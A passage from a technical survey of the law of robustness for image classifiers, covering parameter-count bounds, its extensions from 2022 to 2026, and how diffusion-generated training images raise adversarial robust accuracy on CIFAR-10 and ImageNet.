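**One function rarely fits.** A function with slope $L$, chosen before seeing any data, has an average over all inputs that is either at most 0 or at least 0. If the average is at most 0, the function must rise at least 1 above it wherever the label is $+1$ to fit the data. By isoperimetry, the function rises that far at a random input with probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$. With $d = 3072$, $c = 1$ and $L = 10$, that is less than one in two million. The labels are coin tosses independent of the inputs, so the roughly 25,000 of 50,000 training points labeled $+1$ are independent random inputs. The chance that the function fits all of them is below $10^{-159{,}000}$. For $L = 55$, the bound for a single input exceeds 1, so the argument no longer rules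 anything out.

The chance that at least one of $N$ functions fits is at most $N$ times the chance for one function, so a list of functions with slope 10 needs around $10^{159{,}000}$ members before a fit becomes likely. In general, $\ln N$ must be at least of order $nd/L^2$, so $L$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd/\ln N}$.

**A grid covers all parameter values.** A model with real-valued parameters represents infinitely many functions, but neighbouring parameter values give almost the same output. Rounding each parameter to the nearest point on a fine grid changes the output only slightly. If 1,000 grid values per parameter are enough, there are $1000^p = 10^{3p}$ functions to consider. A slope of 10 then requires $3p$ to be at least 159,000, which means 53,000 parameters. A slope of 1 requires about 5.6 million. (These numbers ignore the small misfit caused by rounding. They are lower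 than $nd/L^2$ by a factor of about 28 because of constants that the short formula leaves out.)

With real labels, a model may mostly be fitting a genuine rule. Bubeck and Sellke split each label into the average label for its input and noise. A model whose output is uncorrelated with the noise can't have a training error much below $\sigma^2$, so a model that fits better must be correlated with the noise. For any function chosen in advance, isoperimetry makes such a correlation very unlikely unless the function is steep. The other two steps are the same as before.

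This argument does not depend on how the training procedure finds the parameters, so *distillation* does not help. Distillation trains a large network and then trains a small one to imitate it, but the law covers every setting of the small network's parameters at once, including the one that imitation leads to.

The small network may also be a part of the large one, with most connections removed. The count of functions then has to include every part that could have been kept. Bubeck and Sellke show that if only $s$ of $p$ parameters are nonzero, $s\log p$ replaces $p$ in the bound, up to the other logarithm. If a million connections are kept out of a billion, again with 1,000 grid values for each, the values add 6.9 million to $\ln N$ and the choice of connections adds at most another 20.7 million. The total is at most four times what the values alone add, so the lower bound on the slope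 falls by at most half. Lowering it much further would require starting from an exponentially large network. A distilled network can still avoid the law like any other network, by not fitting the noise in the original labels.

### A model that reaches the bound

The order $nd$ is correct, because a simple model with about that many parameters does fit smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump on every training point:

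$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\; g(\lVert x - x_i\rVert_2),$$

where $g$ equals 1 at distance 0 and falls smoothly to 0. The points are at least 1 apart, so if each bump ends at distance one half, no two bumps overlap. A bump that falls in a straight line then has slope 2, and the sum fits every label exactly. Specifying this function takes $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each and $n$ labels, which makes $n(d+1)$ parameters. These parameters are the training set itself, so the law says roughly that a smooth fit to noise needs as many numbers as the data contain.

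A smaller budget leads to steeper bumps. Project every input onto a fixed subspace with $d'$ dimensions and place the bumps there. Storing the projected points takes about $nd'$ numbers. The projection shrinks typical distances by a factor of $\sqrt{d'/d}$, so the bumps have to be narrower, and the slope rises by $\sqrt{d/d'} = \sqrt{nd/p}$. For $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3072$:

| Dimensions kept | Numbers stored | Typical distance, compared with no projection | Slope, compared with no projection |
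| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3072 | 154 million | 1 | 1 |
| 768 | 38 million | 1/2 | 2 |
| 123 | 6.2 million | 1/5 | 5 |
| 31 | 1.6 million | 1/10 | 10 |

The construction works when $d'$ is at least of order $\log n$, and in this range it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The sum of bumps is useless as a classifier because it returns 0 on nearly every new input. With coin-toss labels, no other function would do better than guessing. A model can therefore fit its training data perfectly, have a small slope and still have a high robust error on new data.

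A steep slope doesn't prove a high robust error either. A function with many narrow bumps has a large Lipschitz constant but is flat almost everywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that some functions fit the data with an *average* squared slope that is exponentially small in $d$, so no comparable law holds for the average. A classifier might be steepest where no image ever lies. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) also object that multiplying a classifier's score by a constant changes its slope but none of its labels. The law avoids this problem only because it requires outputs close to the numerical labels, which fixes the scale.

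Bubeck and Sellke leave the relation between training error, slope and robust test error as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under squared error, a smooth enough fit below the noise level always has a robust generalization gap. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a model fits every label so smoothly that no allowed perturbation changes its output by more than 0.2, its robust error is at most 0.04 on the training data and at least 0.19 on new data. Having enough parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly would therefore not close the gap between training and test images that Schmidt and colleagues observed.

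### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiment of Madry and colleagues. The smallest network in that experiment had roughly 13,000 parameters, nearly all of them in its fully connected layer. Each doubling of the width roughly quadrupled that number. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, the level expected from random guessing, to about 90% at around $2\times10^5$ parameters, and reached about 95% at around $3\times10^6$.

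A prediction from the law requires a value for $d$. Setting $d$ to 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, gives $60{,}000 \times 784$, or about $4.7\times10^7$. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer independent ways than 784 free pixels could. If the data lie on a curved surface of lower dimension inside the space of all images, the surface's dimension can replace $d$. Bubeck and Sellke prove this for surfaces with enough positive curvature and hope that it holds more widely. They assume an *effective dimension* between 15 and 150 for MNIST.

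| Source of the number | Parameters for MNIST |
| --- | --- |
| One parameter per training image | order $10^4$ |
| Networks that became robust | $2\times10^5$ to $3\times10^6$ |
| Law of robustness, effective dimension 15 to 150 | $10^6$ to $10^7$ |
| Law of robustness, all 784 pixels | about $5\times10^7$ |

The law comes closer than the old rule of one parameter per example. But its predicted range spans a factor of ten, and the network that reached 90% robust accuracy had only a fifth as many parameters as the low end of that range.

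Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative for several reasons. Nobody knows the right effective dimension. Published estimates put it slightly above 10 for MNIST, but the spread of the data matters as well as the number of directions, because a sphere of radius $r < 1$ behaves in the law as if its dimension were $d/r^2$. The noise level is also unclear, since MNIST's labels are almost all correct. Bubeck and Sellke use the error of a reasonably good ordinary classifier, a couple of per cent, as the noise level. Finally, the experiment measured robust accuracy on new images, whereas the law is about training error and slope.

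The experiment also limited perturbations in the maximum norm, while the law uses Euclidean distance. The maximum-norm distance between two images never exceeds their Euclidean distance, so a function that is steep in the Euclidean sense is at least as steep in the maximum norm. The lower bound therefore carries over, but it may be too low by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a proper version for the maximum norm holds, because their proof works with any distance for which the data satisfy isoperimetry.

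The constants are another problem. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with explicit but unoptimised constants. For coin-toss labels and Gaussian inputs that match MNIST in size and dimension, it guarantees a slope of at least 1 only for models with fewer than 50 parameters. Like the Gaussian theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, the proof establishes how the requirement grows with $n$ and $d$, but treating $nd$ as an actual number of parameters assumes that the true constants and logarithms nearly cancel.

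Bubeck and Sellke used the same reasoning to make a bolder estimate for ImageNet, which has $1.4\times10^7$ images of about $2\times10^5$ numbers each. Assuming an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels, they estimated that a robust model would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The networks that researchers had trained robustly on ImageNet by then had between $10^8$ and $10^9$. They suggested that robust models for ImageNet might be missing simply because the networks were too small.

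This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. The estimate of $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters corresponds to an effective dimension between about 700 and 7,000. But one of the studies the paper cites for MNIST puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40. With that value, $nd$ is about $6\times10^8$, within the range of networks that already existed. The correction for spread could explain the difference, since a 40-dimensional sphere of radius 1/5 counts as having dimension 1,000, but nobody had measured ImageNet's spread in this sense when the estimate was made.

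## 2022–2026: how far the law of robustness holds, and what it does not cover

The universal law of robustness assumes isoperimetric data, weights of limited size and numerical outputs with a bounded slope. It implies that fitting noisy labels smoothly requires about $nd$ parameters, but not that $nd$ parameters are enough. It concerns only the training data. Researchers have since tested each of these limits.

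### Data without isoperimetry

The factor $d$ in the law comes entirely from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs with norm at most 1, in any norm, and keep the other assumptions. If the mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\gamma$, where $\sigma^2$ is again the noise level, they obtain

$$\text{Lip}(f) \ge C\gamma\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}$$

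up to logarithms. Under isoperimetry, a function with slope $L$ rarely strays further than about $L/\sqrt d$ from its average. On arbitrary data in the unit ball, we only know that two of its values differ by at most $2L$, and the lower bound loses a factor of $\sqrt d$.

The remaining bound is too weak to force a steep slope. Peter reports that Wu and colleagues also show that any fit below the noise level takes on the order of $n\gamma^2$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. With that many parameters, $\gamma\sqrt{n/p}$ is about 1, and it falls as $p$ grows. On some data, a smooth fit may therefore need hardly more parameters than any other fit. For example, if the training points are well spread over a fixed subspace with few dimensions, Bubeck and Sellke's sum of bumps needs far fewer parameters without becoming steeper.

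Wu and colleagues' bound falls short of the two-layer conjecture by a factor of $\sqrt d$, because the conjecture counts neurons and each neuron has about $d$ parameters. They nonetheless present the bound as a proof of the conjecture for weights of limited size.

Their other bound, of order $\gamma n^{1/d}$, holds for every function, regardless of its number of parameters. When $n$ points lie in a ball, many have a neighbour within about $n^{-1/d}$, and noise often gives the two neighbours different labels. Wu and colleagues call this a curse of big data and suggest discarding training data or padding the inputs with extra coordinates when a dataset is too large for its dimension. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, and reaching 2 would take about $10^{925}$ images. The proven bound is also at least 768 times smaller than $n^{1/d}$, so it gives no reason to discard training images.

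Peter studies cases between isoperimetric and arbitrary data. *Log-concave* distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, can have heavier tails than a Gaussian. For these, Peter proves the original rate with a loss of about $\sqrt{\log d}$, but only if $p$ times a logarithmic factor is at most $61n$. With 50,000 images and a logarithmic factor of 10, the theorem covers models with up to about 305,000 parameters. It shows that a smooth fit in high dimension needs more parameters than that, but it doesn't show that $nd$ are needed. Peter also proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable for distributions with exponential tails.

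A dataset may mix several kinds of input, some more concentrated than others. The original theorem would use the isoperimetry constant $c$ of the least concentrated kind, whereas Peter uses the average. If 99% of the inputs have $c = 1$ and 1% have $c = 100$, using the average of about 2 instead of 100 raises the lower bound on the slope by a factor of 7. This version requires enough examples for the mix in the sample to be typical, and labels that depend only on the input.

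Peter also covers inputs from a Markov chain, where each input depends on the previous one. The rate stays the same, but the number of parameters times the logarithmic factor may not exceed about $n/2{,}700$, and the limit is lower if the influence of past inputs fades slowly. For a model with $K$ outputs, the bound on the slope falls by at most a factor of $\sqrt K$, or about 3 for ten classes. It doesn't fall at all if the noise is independent of the input.

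### Huge weights and pruned networks

Bubeck and Sellke needed a limit on the weights because their proof lays a grid over all parameter values. For two-layer networks, Shmalo avoids the limit by counting functions instead of parameter values. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, so it adds a kink to the network's function along that hyperplane. Kinks along different hyperplanes cannot cancel at typical points. If a function's slope is at most $L$, its derivative can jump by at most $2L$, so on a ball no kink is larger than $2L$, whatever the weights.

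Suppose two neurons share a hyperplane and have output weights of 1,000,000 and −999,999. Together they produce a kink of size 1, so a single neuron with output weight 1 can replace them. After such replacements, all the parameters are bounded, and a grid can cover them again. The resulting bound depends on the number of distinct kinks, so redundant neurons do not lower it.

The argument fails for smooth activations. Two neurons that compute $\psi(t+h)/h$ and $-\psi(t)/h$ have very large weights when $h$ is tiny, but their sum is close to the derivative of $\psi$ and can be smooth. For these activations, Shmalo has results only for networks of up to three neurons, with some restrictions on the dimension. With three layers, any proof must assume a limit on the weights, because Bubeck and Sellke's one-parameter network violates the law.

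Pruned networks raise a different question about what counts as a parameter. Pruning sets most weights to zero, and the *mask* records which weights remain. Bubeck and Sellke had allowed for the worst case, in which the mask is chosen freely to suit the data. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, replace $p$ with an effective count

$$p_{\text{eff}} = s + I(\text{mask};\,\text{data}),$$

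up to logarithms. Here $s$ is the number of remaining weights, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the mask reveals about the training data.

Suppose a network with ten million weights is pruned to 5% of them. If the remaining weights are chosen at random, the mask carries no information about the data, and the effective parameter count is 500,000. A mask chosen by training can carry up to 2.9 million bits, which raises the count to about 3.4 million. The law then permits a slope about 2.6 times smaller than with a random mask, for the same number of remaining weights.

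Kumar and colleagues use this to explain why pruning methods that choose the mask before training barely beat random pruning, even though small subnetworks that train as well as the full network exist. Researchers find those subnetworks by training the full network first. The explanation assumes that masks found through training contain a lot of information about the data. Kumar and colleagues argue for this assumption and report that these masks give networks more capacity at equal sparsity. However, their theorem concerns smooth fits to noisy labels, while practitioners judge pruning methods mostly by ordinary accuracy.

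### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier that outputs only labels jumps at the boundary between classes, so it has no finite slope. Von Berg and colleagues therefore measure its *class stability* $S(f)$, the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Multiplying the classifier's score by a constant leaves $S(f)$ unchanged, so their objection to the original law does not apply to this measure.

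Their main theorem covers finite sets of classifiers, such as all networks of a given shape with 8-bit weights. If the set has $N$ members, $\ln N$ takes the place of $p$; for 8-bit weights it is about 5.5 per weight. The data must satisfy isoperimetry, and $\ln N$ must be at least $n$. Every classifier in the set must have a true error of at least some $R^* \ge \gamma$, for instance because of label noise. If a classifier's *training* error is nevertheless at most $R^* - \gamma$, and $n$ is large enough for the chosen $\gamma$, then its stability is at most of order

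$$\frac{\ln N}{n\sqrt d} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{nd}}.$$

The bound with the square root is the stricter one. It requires in addition that the input space be connected and that the region labelled $+1$ include its own edge. A network with a continuous score meets the requirement on the region if a score of zero counts as $+1$. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3072$, and leaving out constants and $\gamma$, the two bounds give:

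| $\ln N$ | Largest average distance, general case | With the two extra conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 500,000 | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| 2.8 million | 1 | 0.13 |
| 154 million | 55 | 1 |

The data have a size of about 1, so a bound of 1 or more hardly restricts anything. Under the extra conditions, a stable classifier therefore needs $\ln N$ of order $nd$, as in the original law. In general, the theorem only requires order $n\sqrt d$.

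Real-valued weights give an infinite set of classifiers, for which class stability no longer suffices because a small change in the weights can reverse every answer without moving the boundary. For example, changing $w$ from 0.001 to −0.001 in the score $w\tanh(x)$ does this, with the boundary staying at $x = 0$. For infinite sets, von Berg and colleagues instead use the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio never exceeds the class stability and satisfies a bound of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

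An average distance does not determine robust accuracy. If every image is 0.5 from the boundary, no perturbation of size 0.1 changes an answer. If half the images are almost on the boundary and half are 1 away, the average is the same, but an adversary can change half the answers. A low average is more informative, because an average of 0.057 means that at most 11% of images can be 0.5 or more from the boundary.

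Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths up to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. Every network they compared fitted at least 99% of its training data. To estimate class stability, they attacked each image with growing perturbations until the network's answer changed. Stability increased with width, even in MNIST networks whose neurons output only two values, and it followed the same trend as test accuracy. Weight size did not track test accuracy as closely.

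Stability levelled off in the wider networks, which von Berg and colleagues expect because even the best possible classifier has a finite distance to its boundary. The widest eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $nd$, and the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy. The experiments therefore support the direction of the law, but they don't test whether anything changes near $nd$ parameters.

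### Models that stay sensitive at every size

In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) found a model that adding parameters does not make robust. They measure its *sensitivity* at a new input $z$, defined as the length of $z$ times the steepness of the function there. An adversary who changes $z$ by 1% of its length can change the output by roughly 1% of the sensitivity. A robust model's sensitivity must therefore stay bounded as the dimension and the dataset grow.

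In a *random-features* model, the first-layer weights are random, and training adjusts only the output weights. Bombari and colleagues fit the output weights by least squares, choosing the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. They prove that the model's sensitivity is at least of order $n^{1/6}$ with high probability. For very wide models, the law's own lower bound is close to zero, so it does not rule out a robust fit.

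The theorem requires a width well above both $n$ and $d$, and a number of examples that grows more slowly than $d^{3/2}$. The activation must be smooth, and its average slope on standard normal inputs must not be zero. The function $\tanh$ meets this condition because it always rises, while the slopes of $x^2$ on the two sides of zero cancel. In experiments on Gaussian data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, models with $\tanh$ were significantly more sensitive than models with $x^2$.

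The growth is slow, since going from a thousand to a million examples raises $n^{1/6}$ only from about 3 to 10. The result also covers only one training rule, so other output weights might fit the same data more smoothly.

The symmetry of the activation also matters in the *neural tangent kernel* model, which replaces a network with its linear approximation around the initial weights. If the activation is even, meaning that $\psi(-t) = \psi(t)$, Bombari and colleagues prove that the sensitivity is of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$. The model therefore becomes robust in their sense once $p$ is large compared with $nd$, so the size the law requires is also sufficient here. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine robustness, even among models that are linear in their trained parameters.

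### Robust error on new data

Fitting training images robustly may take a far smaller network than classifying new images robustly. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) assume that the two classes are at least $2r$ apart and the perturbation radius is below $r/2$. For any $n$ such training points in the $d$-dimensional unit ball, they construct a ReLU network with about $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, that has zero robust training error. Their lower bound on the number of parameters is only of order $\sqrt{nd}$, so a much smaller network might also suffice. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million and $\sqrt{nd}$ is about 12,000.

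Robustly classifying new data from some pairs of separated classes provably requires a network whose size is exponential in $d$, and a network of exponential size is always sufficient. The lower bound holds even for linearly separable classes and arbitrarily small perturbations, and it applies to every type of model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

A hyperplane can separate two classes that are far apart and still fail to classify them robustly. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 numbers. All but the first are 0 or 1, and a coin toss fixes the label for each of the $2^{3071}$ possible strings of these later numbers. The first number is 0.51 for label $+1$ and 0.49 for label $-1$. Inputs with different labels differ by 1 in at least one later number, so the classes are far apart, and a threshold of 0.5 on the first number separates them. But an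 adversary with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ can set the first number to 0.5 on every input, so that it no longer reveals the label.

A robust network must then store the coin tosses. With $p$ parameters of 32 bits each, a network can represent at most $2^{32p}$ functions, and there are $2^{2^{3071}}$ ways to label the strings, so representing every labelling takes at least about $10^{923}$ parameters. Allowing a small error lowers this bound only slightly.

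The theorem is therefore a worst-case statement. It shows that no network of moderate size can handle every pair of separated classes, but not that classes of photographs are among the hard pairs. In the example, besides a large network, a learner would need exponentially many training examples to discover the labels. But photographs of dogs have much in common, and networks of ordinary size already classify more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images robustly.

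Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new images because of this limit on what networks can represent, and not because of the training algorithms. The theorem doesn't establish that for photographs. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, both the sufficient and the necessary network size are exponential in $k$ instead of $d$, but the theorem doesn't specify the base. For $k = 40$, the size would be about $10^{12}$ with base 2 and $10^{40}$ with base 10.

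The robust generalization gap that More and colleagues derive for smooth fits to noisy labels has an explicit lower bound. If $\hat R$ is the ordinary training error and $L$ the slope, the gap is at least

$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

Perturbations can't raise the error on the training data above the squared term, and no predictor can have an error below $\sigma^2$ on new data. The gap between these errors would exist without any perturbation, so it doesn't explain why robust accuracy on new images is so much lower than ordinary accuracy.

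More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the slope that depends on the perturbation radius. With unlimited data, the bound would be $(\sigma - \sqrt{\hat R})/\varepsilon$, which is 4.4 for a perfect fit to data with $\sigma^2 = 0.19$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For finite $n$, it applies only if $n^{-1/d}$ times an unspecified constant is small. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996. The results don't depend on the number of parameters, and More and colleagues report no experiments. The results also don't guarantee that a model with enough parameters and a small slope will have a low robust error on new data.

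### Checking the ImageNet estimate

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for ImageNet would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Wu and colleagues report that much smaller networks can fit their training images robustly, with $10^7$ to $10^8$ parameters for ImageNet and $10^6$ for CIFAR-10. They regard these sizes as evidence that about $n$ parameters can be enough, but they don't state a perturbation radius or robust accuracy for these networks. Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet networks still had a robust error of 62.7% on new images at their best point in training, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$.

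The estimate is also not a threshold below which robustness is impossible. Taken literally, the estimate that a slope of 1 requires $10^{10}$ parameters means that a network with $10^8$ parameters must have a slope of at least 10. Whether that is too steep depends on the size of the perturbations. If the labels are $\pm1$ and a network fits the training data perfectly with slope $L$, its predictions on the training images don't change under any perturbation shorter than $1/L$.

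If pixel values typically differ from their mean by 0.25, a shift of 4/255 in every pixel is about 6% of that difference, and a slope of 16 is small enough for a classifier to withstand it. The law requires about 250 times fewer parameters for a slope of 16 than for a slope of 1, which lowers the ImageNet estimate to between $4\times10^7$ and $4\times10^8$. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same calculation gives a slope of 8 and 2.4 million parameters instead of 154 million.

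These figures are rough because the law's constants and the effective dimension of photographs remain uncertain. They are close to the sizes that Wu and colleagues mention, so the existence of such networks would not contradict the law. They also weaken the suggestion that ImageNet networks lack robustness simply because they are too small. A proper test would require each network's number of parameters, slope, training error and label noise level.

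## 2021–2026: generated training images and the robust accuracy gap

Networks of ordinary size seem able to fit their training images robustly, so a shortage of training images remained a likely explanation for their low robust accuracy on new ones. In 2019, photographs from the Tiny Images collection had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Carmon and colleagues had already used most of the relevant ones, and the collection's creators later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. From 2021 on, researchers made extra images with a *generative model*, a program that learns from a set of images to produce new ones like them.

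On CIFAR-10, the generative models were trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so they had no extra information about the image classes. Adding their images to the training data still raised robust accuracy at least as much as adding outside photographs had.

### From 50,000 photographs to 100 million images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training, but replaced the downloaded images with generated ones. They trained a generative model on the 50,000 training images and drew new images from it. They pseudo-labelled these with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images. Then they trained the robust network on batches that mixed real and generated images in a fixed ratio.

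The best generator in these experiments was DDPM, an early *diffusion model*. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to its training images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

A network with 267 million parameters had reached 57.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images and 65.87% with photographs from Tiny Images. Gowal and colleagues reached 63.58% with the same architecture using one million DDPM-generated images, and 66.10% using 100 million.

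Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same training procedure but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. Their version of EDM takes the class as an input, so each generated image already has a label, and an ordinary classifier is needed only to discard doubtful images. For their set of one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% of each class that the classifier labelled with the most confidence. For larger sets, they kept every generated image.

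Training with 50 million images generated by EDM raised robust accuracy to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier results on CIFAR-100 were 34.64% with generated images and 36.88% with outside photographs.

Later gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. In 2025, other researchers trained a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other) on 50 million generated images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) list its robust accuracy as 71.31% in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They reached 72.03% themselves by also training the transformer to imitate the diffusion model's internal features.

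| Extra images for CIFAR-10 | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | convolutional, 267 million parameters | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.2 |
| photographs from Tiny Images | same | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 |
| 100 million from DDPM (Gowal and colleagues) | same | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.6 |
| 50 million from EDM (Wang and colleagues) | same | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 |
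| 50 million from EDM, with diffusion features (Huang and colleagues) | vision transformer | 95.13% | 72.03% | 23.1 |

All these figures come from AutoAttack or a mixture of its attacks with MultiTargeted. For the network trained on 100 million DDPM images, the two measurements differ by 0.01 points.

### What the size of the gain depends on

Wang and colleagues varied one choice at a time on a smaller network with 36 million parameters. Each of their epochs has 50,000 images. If 30% of these are real, training for 400 epochs draws generated images 14 million times, regardless of how many different ones are available. The second column of the table is derived from this number.

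| Generated images available | Average uses of each | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

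With real images alone, robust test accuracy peaked after about 90 epochs and then fell by 9 points, a pattern Rice and colleagues had described as robust overfitting. By the end of training, the network's robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. Adding more generated images narrowed this robust generalization gap by lowering robust accuracy on the training images and raising it on the test images. With 500,000 or more generated images, robust overfitting disappeared, so early stopping was unnecessary.

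Increasing the number of generated images from 500,000 to 50 million raised robust accuracy by less than 2 points. This plateau is partly due to the experimental setup, because a training run that uses 14 million images can't gain much from a supply of 50 million. Wang and colleagues also attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity.

Longer training and a larger network both helped. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, 800 epochs were no better than 400. With 50 million images, the small network reached 67.17% after 1,600 epochs and the large one 70.69% after 2,000. At ten minutes per epoch, the larger run takes about two weeks on eight A100 graphics processors. (Researchers later fitted scaling laws to results of this kind.)

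Image quality matters most when it is poor. The usual measure is the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares generated and real images by the features that a pretrained network computes from them. Lower is better. EDM produces worse images if it removes the noise in fewer steps:

| Steps per image | FID | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 35.5 | 57.78% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 62.81% |
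| 20 | 1.8 | 63.35% |
| 40 | 1.9 | 63.03% |

Adding even the crude images generated in five steps raised accuracy by more than 3 points over training without generated images. Going from 10 to 20 steps added only half a point.

Robust training tolerates some wrong labels on generated images. When Wang and colleagues generated images with EDM without specifying a class and labelled them with an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Gowal and colleagues replaced their labelling classifier, which was 95.7% accurate, with one that was 74.5% accurate. The small network they trained lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy but still did better than the best earlier network trained without extra images. Uesato and colleagues had found a similar tolerance for wrong labels with real photographs.

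The best share of real images depends on the generator, and for EDM it was 30% with a million generated images and 20% with larger sets. Training on a million generated images alone, from either diffusion model, gave higher robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 real images alone. Common ways of varying the images during training, such as masking patches or mixing in parts of other images, worked no better than simple cropping and flipping.

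### Why images without new information help

A generator computes its images from the 50,000 training images and random numbers. The whole procedure, including the generator, is therefore a learner with 50,000 examples, and every lower bound on the number of examples applies to it.

In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, generated inputs do not help a learner that already averages its examples. In the earlier worked example, averaging three examples gives a vector $w$ with a robust error of 36%. A generator fitted to these examples would place the two classes around $w$ and $-w$. If the learner averages a million new inputs from this generator, it gets $w$ again, and the robust error is still 36%.

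Generated inputs could still help a learner that doesn't know the classes are two round clouds. A large network can fit three examples with many curved boundaries, but a million generated inputs would teach it that a flat boundary is best. These inputs pass on the assumption built into the generator, which happens to be correct for this task.

With photographs, too, part of the apparent shortage of samples seems to have been a weakness of the training method. On CIFAR-10, 50,000 images are enough for a robust accuracy of about 70% under AutoAttack, whereas adversarial training on these images alone had reached only 57%.

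A generator that memorised the 50,000 training images and returned them at random would have a nearly perfect FID but would be no help in training. Useful generators spread their images over the space between and around the training images, and how they do this depends on the assumptions in their design. Gowal and colleagues compared five generators fitted to the same images. For each generated image, they used features from a pretrained network to find its nearest neighbour among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the other 9,999 generated images. If a generator matched the real distribution, about a third of the nearest neighbours would come from each group.

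| Generator | FID | Neighbour is a training image | Test image | Generated image | Robust accuracy, small network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | – | – | – | 54.44% |
| one Gaussian per class | 117.6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (variational autoencoder) | 26.4 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN (adversarial network) | 13.8 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 55.99% |
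| StyleGAN2 (adversarial network) | 2.6 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (diffusion model) | 3.2 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.73% |

Images generated from the same 50,000 originals raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 6.3 points, so the generator's design must account for much of the difference. DDPM beat StyleGAN2 by 2.6 points even though its FID was slightly worse. Gowal and colleagues suspect that StyleGAN2 memorised a few training images, but the evidence is thin, because its images lay near training images only 0.9 percentage points more often than near test images. Memorisation is much clearer in mixup, where 90% of the blended images had a training image as their nearest neighbour. This may explain why mixup improves robust accuracy so little.

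Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether a diffusion model has learned information that a robust classifier can use. They added a term to the training loss that pulls the classifier's internal features for a perturbed image toward the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy version of the original. Without generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The gain was 0.7 points with a million generated images and 0.6 with 20 million. The networks differed somewhat between these settings, but the smaller gains suggest that the features and the generated images partly provide the same information.

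In a control experiment with a million generated images, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same architecture that had learned to classify noisy images. Imitating this network lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.62%, whereas imitating the diffusion model raised it to 64.09%. The benefit therefore depends on learning to reconstruct images, not just on the architecture or the noise. Reconstruction uses all 3,072 numbers in each image, while a classifier only has to predict one of ten labels.

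### Coverage and the puzzle of the blurry images

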